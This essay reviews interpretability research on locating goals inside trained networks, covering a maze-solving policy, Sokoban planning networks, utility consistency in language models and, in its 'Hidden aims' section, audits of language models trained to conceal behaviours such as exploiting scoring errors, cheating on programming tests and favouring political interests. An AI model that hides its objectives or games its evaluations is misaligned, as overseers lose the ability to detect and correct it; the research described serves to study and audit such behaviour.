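Armstrong argues in *Learning human preferences* that someone could know every step of a program and still have several ways to label its parts "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He suggests adding assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. One reader asked what would follow if no part of a program corresponded to its preferences, and preferences were only an onlooker's interpretation. Another replied with an example from ice hockey. When the teams switch ends, every player starts moving in the opposite direction, but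 an observer who describes the teams' goals separately from their skills has to change only one thing in the description. Armstrong answered that a division people find simple may not be simple for other minds, and that researchers should investigate this empirically.

The hockey example suggests that a separate part for goals would be useful to a network whose goal keeps changing while the skills it needs stay the same, because it could reuse those skills for each goal. If a network has only ever had one goal, training may build that goal into everything it does.

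### The network that went to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained network. Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always putting the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

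In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, three measures of distance correctly predicted the choice between them 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit. This fits shard theory well, although Turner, who helped develop the theory, also supervised the study.

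About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which works like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activity with their activity in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels also carried a little information besides the cheese's location.

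The researchers then removed the cheese and raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a chosen place on one of these maps. The network often went towards the matching part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the way to the chosen square. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. On small mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Steering the network was harder when the square was far from the usual route to the corner.

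Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but they may represent only where the cheese is. Moving a mirage would change the path of a thirsty man walking towards it without changing his thirst. Two of the results support this reading. Subtracting the difference that cheese made to the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding more of that difference did not make the network pursue cheese more. The network also ignored some of the false locations, just as it ignored some real cheese. To replace the goal itself, an experimenter would have to make the network seek something other than cheese, wherever that thing was.

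### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. They trained one probe to read whether a box would later leave each square of the board, and in which direction, and another to read where the player would walk. The readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before moving.

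To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, 98.8% of the edits to the player's route succeeded, as did 80.6% of those to the box's route. With random vectors of similar size, the success rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

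The network therefore kept pursuing its goal when Bush and colleagues changed its plan, as the separable-goal hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that the network's planning would survive a change of goal, which the experiment did not test.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a closely related network makes its plans. Fifty-nine of its 96 channels hold routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap is due to there being more route channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. Eight of the remaining channels mark objects, mostly the targets. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce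 negative values that travel back along a route and erase it.

One of the network's preferences has no such marker. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in training and learned to favour short routes, but the route channels do not record how long a route is. The network chooses short routes because it finishes planning them sooner. If routes grow by two squares in each round of computation, a 6-square route is complete after three rounds and a 10-square route after five. By then the shorter route has begun to suppress the longer one. An auditor who searched the route channels for a number representing the penalty for long routes would not find one, because the preference lies in the way the network plans.

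Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that it plans towards the targets is strong, and they found the same mechanisms in four other networks. But the channels that mark targets, like those that track cheese, may only encode where things are. A stricter test would be to make the network push boxes onto another kind of square just as skillfully. The network might well fail this test, since it has only ever had one goal.

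### Hidden aims in language models

Language models receive a new task with almost every prompt, so it would be useful for them to keep the current task separate from their general skills. An auditor is more interested in aims that persist whatever the prompt says, such as that of an Anthropic model that had learned to exploit errors in its scoring system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated that model found its hidden objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts. For example, they had the model write the user's next message, where it might reveal what it had learned to conceal as an assistant. The audit therefore gives little idea of how much looking inside the model helped the teams find the objective.

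AuditBench measures that contribution more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then questioned each model, using either chat alone or chat and one other tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

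With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly for models with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have.

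Looking inside the model did help in individual cases. One group of models was sceptical of laws regulating AI. For one version of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, where it used features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

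The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. The benchmark also tests whether an auditor can name a behaviour, which is easier than finding a replaceable goal. For example, one of the benchmark's models grows steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, which it could do without having a goal.

### Consistent choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for values in what language models say they prefer. It asked models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then tested whether a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score, could account for the choices. More capable models made more consistent choices. The paper concluded that language models develop value systems of their own, and proposed methods for examining and changing them.

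When there are many outcomes, a model is unlikely to choose consistently by chance. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a model choosing one outcome from each pair could answer in 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways. Only about 3.6 million of these fit a ranking without ties. A model that chose at random would have roughly a one in ten million chance of producing one, so highly consistent choices must have a systematic cause.

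Consistent choices need not come from a stored utility. A model that always chose the outcome in which more people survive would be consistent, but it might count the survivors each time and store no score for any outcome. A model that answered as it expected a thoughtful person to answer could be consistent too. Forcing a model to choose between two options may also make it appear to have a preference when it would otherwise have declined to choose. Even if a probe could recover the scores from a model's activations, researchers would still have to change those scores and check whether the model's actions changed accordingly, especially in tasks that don't ask what it prefers.

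### Are visible goals easier to find?

Researchers have had more success locating goals like cheese and targets than anything like fairness. One explanation is that a goal is easier to find when it refers to a single visible thing. In a network whose channels form maps, a person can see the activity move when the cheese moves. Fairness has no position, and a researcher who wants to vary it must first decide which cases are fair.

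The evidence does not show that networks generally have a separate part for goals. The maze and Sokoban networks are small, do only one task and have activations laid out like the maze or board. Any of these could explain why they were easier to study than language models. If the channels encode only where the cheese or the targets are, the object of the goal was easier to find than the goal itself.

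Whether something requires judgment does not always predict how easy it is to locate. The Sokoban network's route channels have no separate place for the preference for short routes over long ones, even though this preference takes no moral judgment. Liga and colleagues, however, found one direction that shifts verdicts of good and bad across crimes, manners and harvests. That direction is not a goal, but telling good from bad across such different cases does require judgment.

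Whether a network stores a goal separately may depend more on how often the goal changes during training than on whether it is visible. A Sokoban network that had to push boxes onto red squares in some games and blue squares in others would need to keep track of the current colour, and researchers could try to replace that colour with the other. A language model that had to apply different standards of fairness to different users might likewise store the current standard separately. If so, a goal that requires judgment but often changes could be easier to find than a simple one that never changes.
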